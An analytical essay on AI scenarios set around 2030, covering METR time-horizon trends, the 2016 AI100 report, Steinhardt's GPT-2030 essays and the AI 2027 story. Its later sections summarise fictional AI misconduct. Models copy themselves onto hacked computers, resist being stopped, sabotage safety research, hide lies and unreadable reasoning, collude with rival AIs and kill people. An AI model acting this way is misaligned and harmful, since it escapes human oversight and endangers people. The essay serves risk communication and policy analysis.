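# Scenarios of AI in 2030 as a way to communicate governance risks

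## What dated AI scenarios are for

A dated scenario describes the world in a named year. Researchers, think tanks and governments write such scenarios about artificial intelligence because officials have to prepare for systems that nobody has built yet, and they can plan for specific events in a specific year more easily than for a general warning. The careers charity 80,000 Hours gives a short example in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, last updated in October 2026. In its scenario, no company has AI that can transform the economy by 2029, and progress begins to slow. The leading companies are close, however, and in the early 2030s one of them builds an "automated coder", the AI Futures Project's name for AI that can take over an AI company's coding work. AI that beats human experts at almost every cognitive task follows, perhaps a year later, or perhaps only after three to ten years.

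An official can use even this thin sketch to ask whether the company would have to tell anyone about its coder, and whether a regulator could write rules for expert-level AI if it had one year instead of ten.

### Forecasts, explorations, goals and warnings

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a way to check it. In August 2025 the 80,000 Hours article forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had saturated the collection by September 2026, which showed that the forecast was too low.

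An exploratory scenario describes something that could happen, even if its author doesn't think it likely. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built a set of them between August 2024 and April 2025 using a method called morphological analysis. Its staff chose nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations. These included whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, make binding commitments to restrict the most powerful models. The staff removed combinations that seemed contradictory, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios.

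The Centre calls its scenarios "not predictive". For example, its staff left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, circulate without large-scale misuse. They did this because they thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because they thought such worlds were unlikely. Readers therefore can't use the number of scenarios in which something goes wrong to estimate its probability.

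A normative scenario describes a future that its author wants. Planners often pair it with backcasting, which means working back from that future to the steps that would lead there. Someone who favoured the twenty-country agreement would begin with the agreement in force in 2030, then ask which inspectors and earlier deals it would have needed in 2028.

A warning story describes a future that its author wants readers to prevent. In one from 80,000 Hours, millions of coordinated AI agents with access to robots attack, and AI ends up controlling the world's infrastructure and economy. Such a story is hard to evaluate afterwards. If no attack comes, governments may have prevented it by acting on the warning, or the danger may never have been real.

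Dated scenarios cause confusion when author and reader disagree about whether the text is a forecast. 80,000 Hours describes AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's account of AI automating AI research, as an in-depth exploration of a single scenario, not an attempt to pick the most likely outcome. The technologist Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, groups it with "influential forecasts" and checks it against data. Both readings have some basis, because the project published its own forecasts alongside the story. The 80,000 Hours slowdown story also mixes scenario and forecast. Its author gives it a probability of roughly 30% but warns that the number could easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Detail adds to the confusion, because each extra event makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told.

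### From RAND and Shell to AI policy

Scenario writing is older than AI governance. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, wrote out sequences of events by which a nuclear war might begin and unfold. No two nuclear powers had fought a war, so he had no record from which to calculate odds. A scenario let him ask what a commander or a president would face at each step.

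Pierre Wack brought the method into business planning at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s his team described a world in which oil-producing states held back supply and prices jumped, and Shell's managers had considered this possibility before the 1973 oil shock. Wack later explained in the *Harvard Business Review* that he separated what was bound to happen from what was uncertain, and that he cared more about changing managers' assumptions than about predicting correctly.

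Writers on AI policy borrow from both RAND and Shell. The Centre for Future Generations followed a RAND study of technology beyond 2035 in tying technical breakthroughs to specific military and political contingencies. It drew on Shell's 2025 energy scenarios to consider how supply chains and scarce resources can speed up or hold back a technology. It also used "What 2026 looks like", a single detailed timeline that Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, wrote in 2021. The Centre concedes that foresight for governing technology still lacks a standard framework, and it does not present its own procedure as one others can simply repeat.

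Little in AI policy is bound to happen in Wack's sense. Most AI scenarios use measured trends instead, which is why much of the argument about the scenarios is about trends.

### Why 2030

The year 2030 is an attractive date for scenarios partly because officials can budget for it, whereas by 2050 other people will hold their jobs. A law that a parliament passes now will still be in force in 2030, and a power station that a company orders now may be running.

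The other reason concerns what drives AI progress. Companies have improved models largely by increasing training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, and by hiring more researchers to find better methods. 80,000 Hours argues that neither can keep growing at present rates much beyond 2030. The next large increase in compute would cost trillions of dollars, chip factories already devote about half of their most advanced capacity to AI, and data centres would need a large share of American electricity. There are also too few capable researchers to keep expanding the workforce at this pace. On this argument, between 2028 and 2032 either AI will earn enough money and do enough of the research to sustain its own progress, or progress will slow.

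That makes 2030 a natural year to end a scenario, since futures that look alike in 2027 should look very different by then. The argument for that exact year is weaker. 80,000 Hours admits to simplifying, and notes that spending more could ease some of the limits, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI models and companies could pay two or three times as much for it. "2030" in these scenarios is best read as the middle of a roughly five-year window.

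### Extending a trend

Trend extrapolation means extending a measured past rate of change to a future date. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* cites the best-known case, Moore's law. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of the chip maker Intel, saw the density of components on a chip doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. His law held up for more than fifty years, although he lengthened the doubling time to two years in 1975.

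A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. If an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that length doubles every seven months, the system reaches two-hour tasks after seven months, four-hour tasks after fourteen, and eight-hour tasks, a full working day, after twenty-one. Four years contain 48/7, or about 6.9, doublings, so by then the system can complete tasks that take a person about 116 hours, nearly three working weeks.

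That calculation assumes that the rate will hold and that an hour means the same thing at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Critics have challenged both assumptions for the measure now most common in AI scenarios.

### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a small non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls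 as tasks get longer.

Readers often misunderstand METR's time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page for its figures, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the AI works alone. Agents usually finish faster than people do. The chance of success also varies from task to task, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, when its horizon was estimated at about two hours and seventeen minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on newcomers, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, so work that takes an experienced employee two hours can be much harder.

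Estimates of the doubling time differ. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks in January, and in the accompanying notes it reported a similar figure for the whole period (196 days), but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. In October, 80,000 Hours gave a figure of four months for the period since 2024.

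Much of the spread comes from the choice of starting date and some from the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. These revisions made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same, because they lowered earlier points and raised later ones.

Small differences in doubling time grow enormous when somebody extends them. Starting from one-hour tasks, and counting 2,000 working hours to a year:

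| Doubling time | Doublings in four years | Length of task after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6.9 | 116 hours (about three working weeks) |
| 4 months | 12 | 4,096 hours (about two working years) |
| 89 days | 16.4 | about 87,000 hours (over forty working years) |

The projection that assumes a four-month doubling time ends 35 times higher than the one that assumes seven months. Assuming an 89-day doubling time gives a task as long as a whole career, which is a good reason not to extend a rate based on two years of data four years forward.

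For policy, when AI reaches a capability matters more than how many times over it has improved. 80,000 Hours puts the best models in September 2026 at completing three-hour tasks with 80% success. A month of full-time work, about 167 hours, is 5.8 doublings longer. If task length doubles every four months, AI will complete month-long tasks in the late summer of 2028. If it doubles every seven months, that will happen in early 2030. A government that plans for the slower rate will have about a year and a half less to prepare than it expected if the faster rate turns out to be right.

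### Where the measurement runs out

METR can measure a model's time horizon precisely only if its task set includes enough tasks that the model fails. Otherwise the point where the curve crosses 50% success lies beyond the longest tasks, and its position depends on the shape of the curve. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

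The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five and relied on estimates for the other 26. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It also guessed that errors in the human times might be inflating the best models' horizons enough to justify a further cut of about 30%, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

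The estimated doubling time of AI time horizons has held up better than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the time humans take on the tasks through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error is tolerable for a scenario writer because a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which moves a predicted date by about five months if horizons double every four months, or eight months if they double every seven.

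Differences between kinds of work shift the dates much more. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software. If those horizons grow at the same rate, they trail software by about two years on the four-month doubling trend and by three to four years on the seven-month one. A scenario that gives a single date for "AI" to reach month-long tasks leaves out these differences.

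A doubling also may not mean the same thing all along the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. By Lee's figures, the best models crossed this easier range between March 2023, when GPT-4 was at 4 minutes, and December 2024, when o1 was at 40, which may explain part of the recent steepness.

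METR has since tried to extend the range of capabilities it can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its update of 20 November, still describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models kept improving exponentially on some capabilities but did worse on work that called for judgement. METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and considered none of the results useful.

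Naam objects that the whole chart overstates what AI does in real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 report, gives its agents an estimated success rate of 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is far below a 50% success rate on 16-hour tasks, so Naam is right about the level, at least for OpenAI's own research.

Naam's claim that growth is also much slower is harder to settle. OpenAI's estimated success rate on tasks of four to eight hours was 35% in October, higher than its March estimate for tasks half as long. At those modest success rates, the length of tasks the agents could complete therefore more than doubled in seven months, no slower than the 2025 trend. Naam measures at 80% success, and finds that growth from June to October was well below what the METR trend or AI 2027 would imply. An official deciding when to let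 such a system work unsupervised would care more about the 80% figure, and might want an even stricter one.

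## Two earlier pictures of AI in 2030

Two scenarios of AI in 2030 are now old enough to check in part. A panel of seventeen experts wrote one in 2016, before modern language models existed, relying mostly on its members' judgement. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the other in 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4, relying mostly on measured trends. Some of the predictions have already come true, and others would now need very fast change, though any that look wrong in 2026 may still come true by 2030.

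### A typical North American city

The panel wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. Stanford University hosts the study, whose organisers plan to review AI every five years for at least a century. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the panel. Most members were AI researchers at universities and companies, but the panel also included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo.

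A standing committee set the panel's question. The committee considered a survey of AI's subfields, or a study of one technology or one use, such as healthcare. It chose life in 2030 because the uses of AI would affect one another and interact with other changes in society. It chose cities because most people live in them, and a typical North American city because cities around the world differ too much for one panel to cover. The panel then picked the eight areas where it expected AI to matter most: transport, home robots, healthcare, education, poor communities, public safety, work and entertainment.

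This framing is attractive because readers can easily picture a commute or a visit to the doctor. It also shaped which risks the panel could discuss. The committee left out military uses because they fall outside city life, though it insisted that they deserved attention. And a scenario about daily life in one city has little room for rivalry between governments or events inside an AI company, which are the main sources of risk in AI 2027.

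### Cars, scans and classrooms

The panel was boldest about transport. It expected self-driving cars to become commonplace soon and cited a forecast of wide adoption by 2020. It thought that by 2030 city-dwellers would own fewer cars and live further from work, and that traffic jams and parking problems would disappear. In 2026 passengers can hail driverless taxis in several American cities, but most people still drive themselves and sit in traffic. The panel was right that software could learn to drive in a city, but its predictions about city life would come true only if people replaced or gave up a large share of their vehicles within four years.

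The panel was more cautious about healthcare, and its predictions there were more accurate. It thought that radiology would probably not be fully automated within fifteen years, but that software would help to sort scans and give a second opinion. Radiologists still read scans, often with software that flags the urgent ones. The panel blamed slow progress on medical regulators, privacy rules and badly designed electronic records as much as on the technology. It also expected the cost of reliable machinery to limit home robots to narrow jobs. The robot vacuum cleaner was the standard example of a home robot in 2016 and still is.

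In education, the panel expected software tutors, virtual reality and online courses to spread without replacing teachers. It was right that teachers would remain, but it had in mind tutoring programs that specialists build for one subject, such as algebra or a foreign language. Many students now get help in every subject from a general-purpose chatbot that wasn't designed as a tutor.

Few of the panel's claims about work have dates, so they are hard to score, and an official could not use them to decide whether to fund retraining in 2020 or in 2040. The panel expected AI to replace tasks more than whole jobs "in the near term" and to affect radiologists, truck drivers and gardeners "in the not too distant future". It thought AI was highly unlikely to replace all human jobs within a generation. In the long run, however, it thought most citizens might be unable to earn a decent living from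 their labour, and suggested that countries might need a guaranteed basic income.

### Reassurance and advice

The panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, reasoning that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own or was likely to soon. It called the superhuman robots of films probably impossible. It took other dangers seriously, including biased policing software, mass surveillance, hackers who attack connected cars, and media companies that control what each person sees. It also accepted that people would use AI to do harm.

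A critic in HuffPost thought the report's most important message to the public was not to be afraid, and complained that the report repeated this on every page. The panel wanted to reassure people because, it argued, fear would lead governments to make mistakes that slowed AI or drove it underground, which would also hold back safety research.

The panel advised governments at every level to hire people who understand AI, and wanted more money and fewer legal obstacles for research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects. It preferred regulation modeled on privacy law, in which legislators set broad duties, require companies to be open about what they do, and punish those that don't comply. It opposed rules that were simply "more" or "stricter". At least sixteen American agencies already regulated industries that use AI, and the panel wanted their experts to work out questions such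 as who pays when a self-driving car crashes.

The advice on expertise still holds, because a government needs people who understand AI whether progress is fast or slow. The advice against tougher rules depends more on the panel's forecast that companies would introduce AI gradually, giving society time to adapt. If progress comes in jumps, a regulator that waits for problems to appear will have less time to deal with them.

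The report influenced discussions on government advisory boards in several countries, and university teachers used it in AI courses, according to the next report in the series, the *2021 Study Panel Report* (2021) from AI100 (the study's short name). This fits what the organisers wanted, as Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, describe the report as a catalyst for conversation about how society might shape and share the technology.

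### What the panel missed

The largest development that the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel missed was the general-purpose language model. The panel correctly wrote that no general-purpose AI existed, but its claim that each application needed years of specialised research soon stopped being true. A company can now train one model on a huge amount of text, and its customers can use it for legal research, programming, medical questions and homework.

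The panel had noticed most of the developments behind today's AI. Its members knew that deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on data, was overtaking older methods. They expected machines to hold conversations and hoped for an AI assistant for doctors that could talk freely. But they thought researchers would run into the limits of deep learning and return to some of the older methods. Instead, AI companies pushed deep learning much further. The mistake is understandable, since Google researchers didn't introduce the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, until 2017.

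The panel's failure to anticipate general-purpose models matters more for policy than its error about traffic. The panel divided AI into areas of life, much as the United States divides regulation among agencies. A road-safety agency can test the software in a car, and a medical regulator can test the software that reads a scan. But many agencies each have authority over only part of what a general-purpose model does, and no agency covers all of it. Officials who prepared with the 2016 scenario would have had no reason to think about that problem.

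### Steinhardt's imaginary model

In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, Steinhardt (2023) thought people often predict AI progress by taking the best current system and adding whatever improvement feels reasonable, which is usually too little in a fast-moving field. He proposed extrapolating from past trends instead, then adjusting for anything likely to speed progress up or slow it down. He used this method to project the skills, speed and computing resources of "GPT-2030", a hypothetical language model in 2030.

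To forecast skills, Steinhardt looked at test scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, AI had improved by more than 30 points in a year and reached 50%. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, a new method had raised the score from 7.8% to 25.5%. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2028 and to score 80% on APPS by 2027, which would beat all but the very best programmers. Steinhardt concluded that GPT-2030 would probably be superhuman at coding, hacking and mathematics.

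For hacking, he cited no series of test scores, but argued that it would improve along with coding and that a model could search far more code for weaknesses than a person could. He had firmer evidence on mathematics and made a specific prediction. If GPT-2030 and the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego, were given the same five random theorems from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, he saw a 50% chance that the model would prove more of them than the median professor and usually be faster on those it proved.

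### Nearly two million years of work

Steinhardt's most striking number is the amount of work such a model could do. Training a model takes a huge number of chips, and once training ends, the company can use the same chips to run copies. He therefore asked how much work a company could get by using as much computation to run a model as it had used to train it.

Steinhardt started with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Training it took about 3.1 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The model uses about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, so the computation used to train it could produce roughly 9 × 10^11 tokens. He estimated that a person thinks at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that rate, a person would need about 3,400 years to think the same number of tokens.

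He then projected training compute forward. One published extrapolation gave 4.7 × 10^28 FLOP for 2030 and Metaculus gave 2.3 × 10^27, so he took a figure in between, 10^28, which is about 33,000 times what GPT-3 needed. The amount of work does not grow by the same factor, because larger models cost more to run. Under the "Chinchilla" scaling law, a rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data, the best size for a model grows with the square root of its training compute. The number of tokens a company could produce for the cost of training therefore grows by the square root of 33,000, or about 180. GPT-3 was also four times larger than the rule recommends, which adds another factor of four:

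3,400 years × 180 × 4 ≈ 2.5 million years

Finally he allowed for a shortage of good training text, which could make the factor of 180 as low as 12, or for synthetic text and better training methods, which could raise it to 200. He settled on 100 and gave a final estimate of 1.8 million years of human work. (His rounded factors actually multiply to about 1.4 million, but the difference is small beside his range.)

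| Property of GPT-2030 | Steinhardt's estimate | His range |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the cost of training | 1.8 million years | 0.4 to 10 million years |
| Speed of one copy | 5 times human thinking speed | 0.5 to 20 times |
| Shared learning in one day | 2,500 human years | none given |
| Work before it needs correction | several human working days | "very rough" guess |

Each range covers the middle half of the outcomes he thought possible, so he expected the actual outcome to fall outside it half the time. He added that the ranges were probably too narrow.

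### Speed and shared learning

The speed estimate came from timing real models. In April 2023 GPT-4 wrote about 370 words a minute, close to human thinking speed, and a smaller OpenAI model wrote 1,200. Bigger models would be slower, but better chips would make them faster. After more than ten hours with the data, Steinhardt was still very unsure which effect would be larger, and guessed that models in 2030 would work at five times human speed. A reader commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of *What will GPT-2030 look like?* reported that a later version of GPT-4 had briefly reached about 3,000 tokens a minute, six times Steinhardt's human figure, before falling back to 1,200. By that account, a model exceeded the 2030 estimate soon after it was made, although the number of words a model writes is a poor measure of how much useful work it does.

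Steinhardt used this speed to claim that GPT-2030 could finish its 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months. His reasoning is wrong because running copies faster does not give a company more computing power. If training took 1.2 years, the upper limit he uses elsewhere in the essay, the same chips would need about 1.2 years to do as much computation again. Finishing in 2.4 months would take six times as many chips. He does say that a company could buy enough chips to run perhaps ten times as many copies, so his figure is possible, but not with the training hardware alone.

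Steinhardt makes a related error about very fast copies. By spreading each copy over more chips, a company can make it *k*² times faster if it accepts *k* times less work in total. With *k* = 5, a copy goes from 5 times human speed to 125 times. Steinhardt says that 360,000 such copies could each do a year's work in three days. But by his own rule, the number of copies must fall by a factor of *k*³, or 125, from 1.8 million to 14,400. That would still be a remarkable workforce, but it is 25 times smaller than the one he describes, and an official planning for a sudden burst of AI work should use the smaller number.

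The estimate of shared learning assumes that copies of a model have the same internal settings, so all of them can use an improvement that one copy learns. If a million copies each learn for a day, together they gain a million days of experience, or more than 2,500 years. Steinhardt estimated the number of copies in two ways, from the chips a company would own and from the number of people who might use its chatbot. He also cited evidence that training works well on very large batches of data. But a model would learn much less from a million people asking similar questions than from 2,500 years of varied experience, so the estimate of 2,500 years is better read as an upper limit.

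Steinhardt thought GPT-2030 would be bad at some tasks that people find easy, would have to wait for physical experiments, and would get stuck. He guessed that it could do several days of human work before someone had to correct it, which would take it a few hours at five times human speed. He therefore expected the largest effects where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics. In machine learning, he thought the model would run experiments and write them up while people chose the questions and judged the answers.

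### Four ways it could go wrong

One commenter on the essay objected that Steinhardt had said nothing about misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The commenter also argued that if GPT-2030 would greatly speed up AI research, a model from 2027 would already speed it up somewhat, so GPT-2030's abilities would arrive before 2030. Steinhardt's forecast does not include this feedback.

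He took up misalignment later that year in *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (2023), which tells four stories. For these he added human-level planning and decision-making to the imaginary model and called it "GPT2030++". In three of the stories, training gives the model a "drive", a consistent pattern of behaviour that pushes towards an outcome nobody wanted.

In one story, a user asks a model to collect every fact it can find about physics and leaves it running for weeks. As the model continues its own earlier pattern, its tendency to gather information grows stronger until it overrides the safety training. The model breaks into other computers to run more copies of itself. When it works out that people will try to stop it, it disrupts power grids and communications.

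Another scenario takes place over months or years. Competing companies let AI make their business decisions and train it to be as ruthless as the law allows. One company goes too far, and its AI plans to eliminate all competitors. The AI develops cheap household robots that can secretly make a poison, waits until people have bought hundreds of millions of them, and then uses them as an army.

In the cyberattack story, a government uses AI to attack a single target, in an operation like North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. The model makes smaller copies of itself to fit the computers it has broken into. Some copies lose the instruction to stay on target, and because these spread best, they take over most of the world's computers and phones. In the last story, terrorists steal a model that is capable in biology, recruit a few trained biologists and spend two years making a virus deadlier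 than any in nature.

### Numbers inside the stories

Steinhardt used his earlier estimates to test whether the stories could work. He assumed that one copy of the model, thinking at human speed, would need at most 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. A hacker with 10^18 FLOP per second could then run 2,500 copies, which together would do about fifty years of thinking in a week. CoreWeave, a cloud-computing company, had at least 3,500 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the time, and 30% of them would have supplied that much computing power.

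Engineers told him that a model spread across home computers would run about a thousand times less efficiently, so the hacker would need 10^21 FLOP per second. He thought someone could plausibly assemble only roughly 10^18, so he concluded that a break-in at a small data centre was the likelier route. Unlike a general warning that AI "might escape onto the internet", this conclusion suggests to policymakers where to spend money on security.

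Experts also made Steinhardt less confident in the virus story. Two biologists thought that version was probably infeasible, partly because the terrorists could not test their designs on people, but they considered other routes to a virus that kills 1–10% of humanity more feasible. Steinhardt ultimately ranked the business and cyberattack stories as the most plausible and the virus story as the least. The difficulties he found with hacking and bioweapons moderately lowered his overall estimate of catastrophic risk.

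He gave each story between a 3% and a 20% chance that "something like it" was possible, assuming that someone had built GPT2030++. This differs from the chance that the event will happen, because a catastrophe can be possible and never occur.

### How Steinhardt's forecasts look in 2026

Mathematics is his clearest success. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores at the Olympiad in July 2025, three years ahead of the Metaculus forecast he had quoted, and AI has since saturated FrontierMath, a collection of problems with answers that a computer can check. His bet was about proofs, so he has not won it yet, but a forecast that sounded extreme in 2023 now looks, if anything, slow.

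He was right about the direction of progress in coding, but it is still in doubt whether models will reach the level he predicted. The best models' 80% time horizon was about three hours in September 2026, much longer than GPT-4's. But programmers regularly finish projects that take weeks, so "superhuman" is not yet a fair description of how well models do the whole job.

The three-hour horizon also gives a rough check on his guess that GPT-2030 would work for several days between corrections. If "several days" means a forty-hour week, the best models' horizon has to double another 3.7 times. That would happen around the end of 2027 if it doubles every four months, or in late 2028 if it doubles every seven. So he probably underestimated the model's autonomy, which matters because he expected the need for human oversight to limit much of the model's effect.

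He may have been right that researchers would still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, since METR failed to get useful evaluation designs from models.

Two of his four stories depend on his claim about hacking, but scores in coding and mathematics cannot settle that claim. An attacker has to find a way into a network, move between machines and avoid the people defending it, and a model that writes excellent code can still fail at any of these steps. Testing the claim requires having a model attack a realistic network and recording how far it gets.

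### Judgement against extrapolation

Steinhardt predicted the abilities of language models much more accurately than the panel did. The panel predicted well on radiology and home robots, where it relied on its members' knowledge of hospitals and machinery. Steinhardt was also cautious about the physical world, giving only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a detailed model Ferrari by itself.

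The two cases don't show that extrapolation works for software and expert judgement for everything else. The panel wrote seven years earlier, when a forecaster using Steinhardt's method would have had little to work with because there was no run of language-model scores to extend. The panel's overconfidence about cars also looks a lot like extrapolation. The panel noted that no team had finished a desert race for driverless cars in 2004 and that there had been "speedy and surprising progress" within eight years, and it expected the speed to continue.

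Steinhardt used judgement throughout. He chose 100 from a range of 12 to 200, and he guessed the model's speed after failing to find a clear trend. The Olympiad date that proved three years too late came from a crowd of forecasters.

The questions also differed. Steinhardt mostly asked what a model could do, while the panel mostly asked how people would live. A new skill can appear as soon as a company trains the model, but a city of driverless cars also needs factories, insurance, new laws and millions of willing customers. A fair comparison would put the same questions, on the same day, to a panel and to someone extending trends. It would need enough questions that one lucky answer about mathematics or one bad answer about traffic did not decide the result.

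## How AI 2027 was built and challenged

Steinhardt's forecast left out the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. That speedup drives the plot of AI 2027, which five writers published on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, was a former OpenAI researcher who had written the 2021 timeline "What 2026 looks like". Eli Lifland was a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander, by his account in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, volunteered part-time and rewrote the others' text in a livelier style.

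Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time. They started with the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again, many times. The ending they found most plausible was a disaster, so they wrote a second, more hopeful one from the same premises.

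They also ran tabletop exercises, in which people play roles such as the US president, the head of an AI company or the AI itself and decide what to do as events unfold. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* website lists about 25 exercises, though its staff write elsewhere of "more than a dozen". These exercises can reveal moves that a writer would otherwise miss. They provide little evidence about how fast AI will improve, because someone has to set the pace of progress before play begins.

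### From clumsy agents to a vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In mid-2025 AI agents can order a meal, but they bungle so many tasks that few people use them. By the end of the year OpenBrain is building data centres that can train a model with 10^28 FLOP, about 500 times as much as GPT-4 needed. In early 2026 its Agent-1 model helps researchers improve their algorithms 50% faster. In mid-2026 China, which has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, starts merging its AI companies around DeepCent. By the end of 2026 AI can do much of a junior programmer's work, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington.

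In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's safety team finds that the model might be able to hack into other servers, copy itself there and survive, so the company does not release it. China steals it in February. AI 2027 describes the theft in detail. About 25 servers each leak 4% of the model, slowly enough to avoid a suspicious spike in traffic, and the operation takes under two hours.

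In the scenario, two research breakthroughs in March produce Agent-3. One lets the model reason in long strings of numbers that people cannot read, whereas earlier models had to write their reasoning in words. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers sped up thirty times. In April the company trains Agent-3 to be honest and catches it lying less often, but nobody can tell whether it is lying less or has become better at hiding its lies.

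In May, the British government's AI institute still knows nothing about Agent-3. OpenBrain had promised to share its models before "deployment", which it interprets as public release. This two-sentence episode is among the most useful in the story for officials, because they can check today how existing agreements define the word.

By June OpenBrain makes a year's algorithmic progress every month. In July it releases a cheaper model, and an outside tester finds that the model could guide amateurs through making a biological weapon. In August the White House draws up plans to seize rival companies' data centres and to bomb Chinese ones, while diplomats consider possible terms for an arms-control treaty. In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and speeds up algorithmic progress fiftyfold. Safety researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety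 tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using its intelligence to sabotage the work.

In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times* in October. The government sets up a committee with the company to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, while DeepCent is two months behind.

### Two endings

In the first ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to OpenBrain. Agent-5 gives officials such good advice that they hand it increasing authority. America and China build robot armies, then replace their rival AIs with a joint one, Consensus-1, under what looks like a peace treaty but is in fact a bargain between the two AIs at humanity's expense. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons to free up the land they occupy.

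In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut off communication between copies of Agent-4, question them separately and catch them in contradictory lies. The researchers shut Agent-4 down and build models that reason in plain English, so people can read what the models are planning. The president forces the other American companies to sell most of their chips to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. America's AI and China's then negotiate a settlement in July 2028, in which the Chinese AI secretly betrays its own government. People live in comfort by 2030, but a small committee controls the most powerful technology ever built.

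The two endings diverge because two members vote differently. The slowdown delays superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, by only four months. OpenBrain reaches it in December 2027 in the first ending and in April 2028 in the second. The delay matters because researchers use it to change how they build the models.

Larsen and his coauthors did not recommend either course. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want a "verified slowdown" agreed by the United States and China, which would spread development over many years, perhaps a decade.

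### The forecasts behind the story

Five research supplements support the plot. The compute forecast estimates how many chips each company and country will have, and what they can do with them. The figure of 200,000 copies of Agent-3 comes from this forecast, in which the AI Futures Project assumes a model with roughly ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and gives it 6% of OpenBrain's computing power. The security forecast rates OpenBrain's defences on a scale devised by RAND. In early 2026 the company can keep out only low-priority attacks by capable hackers, and its defences have improved by one level when China attacks.

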